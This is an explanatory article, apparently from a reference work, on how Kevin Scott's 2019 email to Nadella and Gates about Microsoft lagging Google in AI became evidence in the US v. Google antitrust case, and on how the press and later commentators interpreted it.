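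Nadella told the court that the investment could just as easily have returned nothing. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and its own AI teams had to go without scarce processors. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was leaving much of the work on its most important technology to another company, and he called this "a massive dependency". In April 2022, as he prepared the $10 billion investment, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft later overtook it. Gates had advised Nadella to build the technology in-house, which would have avoided the dependence on OpenAI, but Nadella went ahead with the investment.

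## How did the e-mail become public, and how was it received?

The e-mail became public as evidence in a lawsuit against Google. In October 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google for illegally protecting a monopoly in web search. Judge Amit Mehta tried the case without a jury from September 2023. The case centred on contracts in which Google paid Apple, other phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default.

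Microsoft was not a party to the case, but both sides used its documents and called its executives as witnesses because its search engine, Bing, was the main rival that these contracts had supposedly harmed. Scott's e-mail was one of Google's exhibits.

### Why Google wanted it as evidence

The plaintiffs based much of their case on Google's advantage in user data. A search engine can improve by recording what people search for and which results they click. Because Google was the default on most devices, it got most of the searches, and the plaintiffs argued that Bing got too few to catch up. They called this advantage "scale", which is different from what Scott meant by "ML scale". The plaintiffs also argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) that the contracts had reduced investment throughout the market.

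Google replied in its *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) that Bing was worse because Microsoft had neglected it. Google argued that Microsoft had employed too few search engineers, bought too little hardware and let its index of the web fall behind. It also argued that Microsoft had invested too little in AI, until its executives concluded that they needed OpenAI if only to have the "right AI ambition". That phrase isn't in the legible part of Scott's e-mail, but the argument matches what he wrote about Microsoft's infrastructure and its small deep-learning teams.

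Google also used AI to answer the argument about data. Large language models learn mainly from text and need little or no click data. Google pointed out that when Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing's ranking system, Bing's results improved more than they had in two decades, and that the model used no click data. Google's expert Edward Fox had also tested how much worse Google's results would be with only as much user data as Bing had, and found a loss equal to 2.9% of the quality gap between the two search engines. If Fox was right, Bing's shortage of users explains little of the gap, and Microsoft's slowness with language models could explain more. Scott's remark that "BERT-like models" had raised one of Google's scores by ten points fits this argument.

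The e-mail is good evidence that Microsoft was behind in training models in 2019, but the public part doesn't show why. The plaintiffs could answer that a search engine shut out of most devices has less reason to spend. The Justice Department went further, arguing that ChatGPT and other inventions might have appeared years earlier without Google's monopoly.

Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. He found that it had broken the law to keep its monopoly and that its default contracts had reduced rivals' incentive to invest in search. Google's account of Microsoft's failures did not win it the case, whatever weight Mehta gave to Scott's e-mail.

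### Nadella's testimony in October 2023

Nadella testified on 2 October 2023, when the e-mail was still sealed. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023) reports that he blamed Bing's weakness on unfair tactics by Google. Pierce (2023) gives the fullest account of his testimony in *Satya Nadella tells a court that Bing is worse than Google*. Nadella told the court that defaults were "the only thing that matter" in changing what users do, and that Microsoft had been prepared to lose up to $15 billion a year to make Bing Apple's default search engine.

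Google's lead lawyer, John Schmidtlein, then questioned Nadella for nearly two hours about Microsoft's failures, from MSN Search in 1998 to Windows Phone. Schmidtlein argued each time that Google had invested more and done the work better. Nadella often replied "correct" or "that sounds right", but he still maintained that defaults were decisive.

The Justice Department's lawyer and Mehta both asked Nadella how AI, and the OpenAI partnership in particular, would change search. Earlier that year he had talked of making Google "dance", a remark he now attributed to "the exuberance of someone who has 3 percent share". He thought AI might disrupt the market a little, but said it might also strengthen Google if publishers signed deals that let only Google use their material.

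According to some coverage in May 2024, Nadella testified about Scott's e-mail itself, but Pierce mentions no such exchange. The later coverage attributed to Nadella a remark that working with companies like OpenAI helped Microsoft keep innovating in search. That remark is about the partnership, and he could have made it without discussing the e-mail. The court heard some evidence in private, so a lawyer may have asked him about the e-mail then.

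### The New York Times's request

Microsoft wanted the e-mail to stay sealed because it contained confidential business information. The New York Times, which had joined the case to get access to sealed material, argued that the public's need to see the e-mail outweighed Microsoft's interest in privacy. Judge Mehta read his decision aloud on 24 April 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's docket for *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*, he granted the newspaper's request in part and gave the parties until 30 April to disclose specific portions of the exhibits.

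Mehta applied the Hubbard factors, a test named after a 1980 appeals court decision. Under it, a judge considers how much the public needs the document, how much of it is already public, who objects to disclosure, how strong their privacy and property interests are, and whether disclosure would harm them in court. The judge also considers why a party introduced the document. A document that bears on the judge's decision is harder to keep secret than one that is merely in the court's files.

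Mehta allowed Microsoft to black out parts of Scott's e-mail that contained "sensitive statements" about its business strategies. He ordered the release of other parts because they "shed light on Google's defense concerning relative investments" by the two companies in search.

The public version probably has so much about Google and so little about OpenAI because Mehta was choosing passages that mattered to a case about search. Scott's comparison of Microsoft with Google was highly relevant to that case, while his views on OpenAI's researchers or a possible deal would have counted as business strategy. Scott may therefore have been less preoccupied with Google than the legible paragraphs suggest. Most journalists who wrote about the e-mail that week did not allow for this.

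### The first week of coverage

The exhibit came out on Tuesday 30 April, two days before closing arguments. Business Insider reported it first, and was more careful than some of the outlets that followed. *Read the email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates* (2024) said that worries about Google "may have been" what spurred Microsoft to invest. It also noted that a large section of the e-mail was redacted, and printed the rest. Quartz hedged too, writing that the partnership "likely" came from a fear of Google's dominance.

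Microsoft did not immediately respond to Business Insider, which had contacted it outside working hours, and did not respond to Confino. Its official explanation was still that the partnership was meant to speed up AI breakthroughs and share their benefits broadly.

Other outlets stated the cause of the investment as fact. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* reported that alarm and envy among Microsoft's executives had "spurred an urgency" that led to the investment. TechSpot made much the same claim in its headline, *Microsoft's multibillion dollar investment in OpenAI came from fear of falling behind*, but acknowledged that it was guessing that the redacted text was about an investment.

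The word "envy" has some basis in the e-mail. Scott admired the ambition of OpenAI and Google's two labs, and he called Gmail's auto-complete "scarily good". But he mostly described a practical problem, which was that Microsoft couldn't train a large model without months of extra work. His remark about a "game-playing stunt" referred to all three labs, though Engadget took it to be about Google alone, and probably about its Go-playing systems. The game that had caused Scott the most trouble was Dota 2, which OpenAI's system played.

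Some reports said Scott was "very, very worried" that he had made "a mistake" by dismissing Google's games, which combines two separate statements. Scott said he had been mistaken to dismiss the three labs, and he was worried about Microsoft's weakness in training models. The error is significant because it presents a warning about the company's equipment and staff as an executive's regret about his own judgement.

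One headline called the decision to invest "rushed". The legible part of the e-mail doesn't show how quickly Microsoft decided, so the claim seems to rest on the six weeks between the e-mail and the announcement. But Scott had already described OpenAI to Nadella as an investment in November 2018. Journalists writing in May 2024 had little chance of knowing this, since the evidence emerged later, in Musk's lawsuit. They did know they were seeing only a small part of one message, and should have been cautious about how the decision began.

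Confino also made smaller mistakes. He wrote that ChatGPT was released more than four years after the e-mail, but the gap was less than three and a half years. He also described a "four-page email", but four pages is the length of the whole exhibit, which includes more than Scott's message.

Tech News, a newsletter carrying The Verge's report, was one of the few to point out that Scott seemed to be replying to Nadella or Gates, and that nobody could tell who had started the discussion. It also repeated a Business Insider report from the same week that Gates had been meeting OpenAI regularly since 2016 and had helped broker the deal. The claim about brokering is hard to reconcile with Nadella's later testimony that Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Gates could easily have followed OpenAI's research while opposing the investment, but he is less likely to have helped broker a deal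 he opposed.

### Later readings

Commentators soon began to use the e-mail in arguments about the whole partnership. Thurrott's *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership* uses it to explain why Microsoft worked with OpenAI instead of relying on its own AI teams. The legible text supports part of this explanation, because Scott described those teams as small and slow to grow. The claim that paying OpenAI was the better remedy comes from the board memo, which was not public at the time.

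A week after the release, Fortune (2024) brought up the e-mail while asking whether Microsoft would keep funding OpenAI's pursuit of AGI. Altman had just told students at Stanford that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion.

Confino saw the e-mail as part of an "AI race" that was about to become an arms race. "Race" is fair in the ordinary sense, since Scott measured Microsoft's position by how many months or years it was behind Google and wanted to close the gap. People who worry about AI safety often mean something worse by the word, in which companies take less care than they would like because they expect their rivals to do the same. In the public part of the e-mail, Scott mentioned no precaution that Microsoft was dropping, or thinking of dropping, to catch up, but that part alone isn't enough to tell whether this kind of race was under way in 2019.

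In 2026 Sherwood News suggested a different motive, that Microsoft had invested to keep OpenAI away from competitors such as Amazon. It quoted another e-mail, which described a worst case in which OpenAI left for Amazon. Sherwood first named the writer as Horvitz but has since corrected this to Zander, which agrees with PC Gamer. Zander wrote in January 2018, seventeen months before Scott's e-mail, and Microsoft let OpenAI leave anyway. His message shows that the fear of Amazon existed, but it is weak evidence that this fear decided the 2019 investment.

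Sherwood News drew on documents from Musk v. Altman, a case that journalists covered closely in 2026. Scott's June 2019 e-mail received little of that coverage. GeekWire, for instance, mentioned it as one of several documents about Microsoft's reasons for investing. Musk's lawyers found the March 2018 e-mail about OpenAI's donors more useful. The 2019 e-mail did little for their case because Scott's worry about Google was an ordinary business reason for Microsoft to invest. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late.
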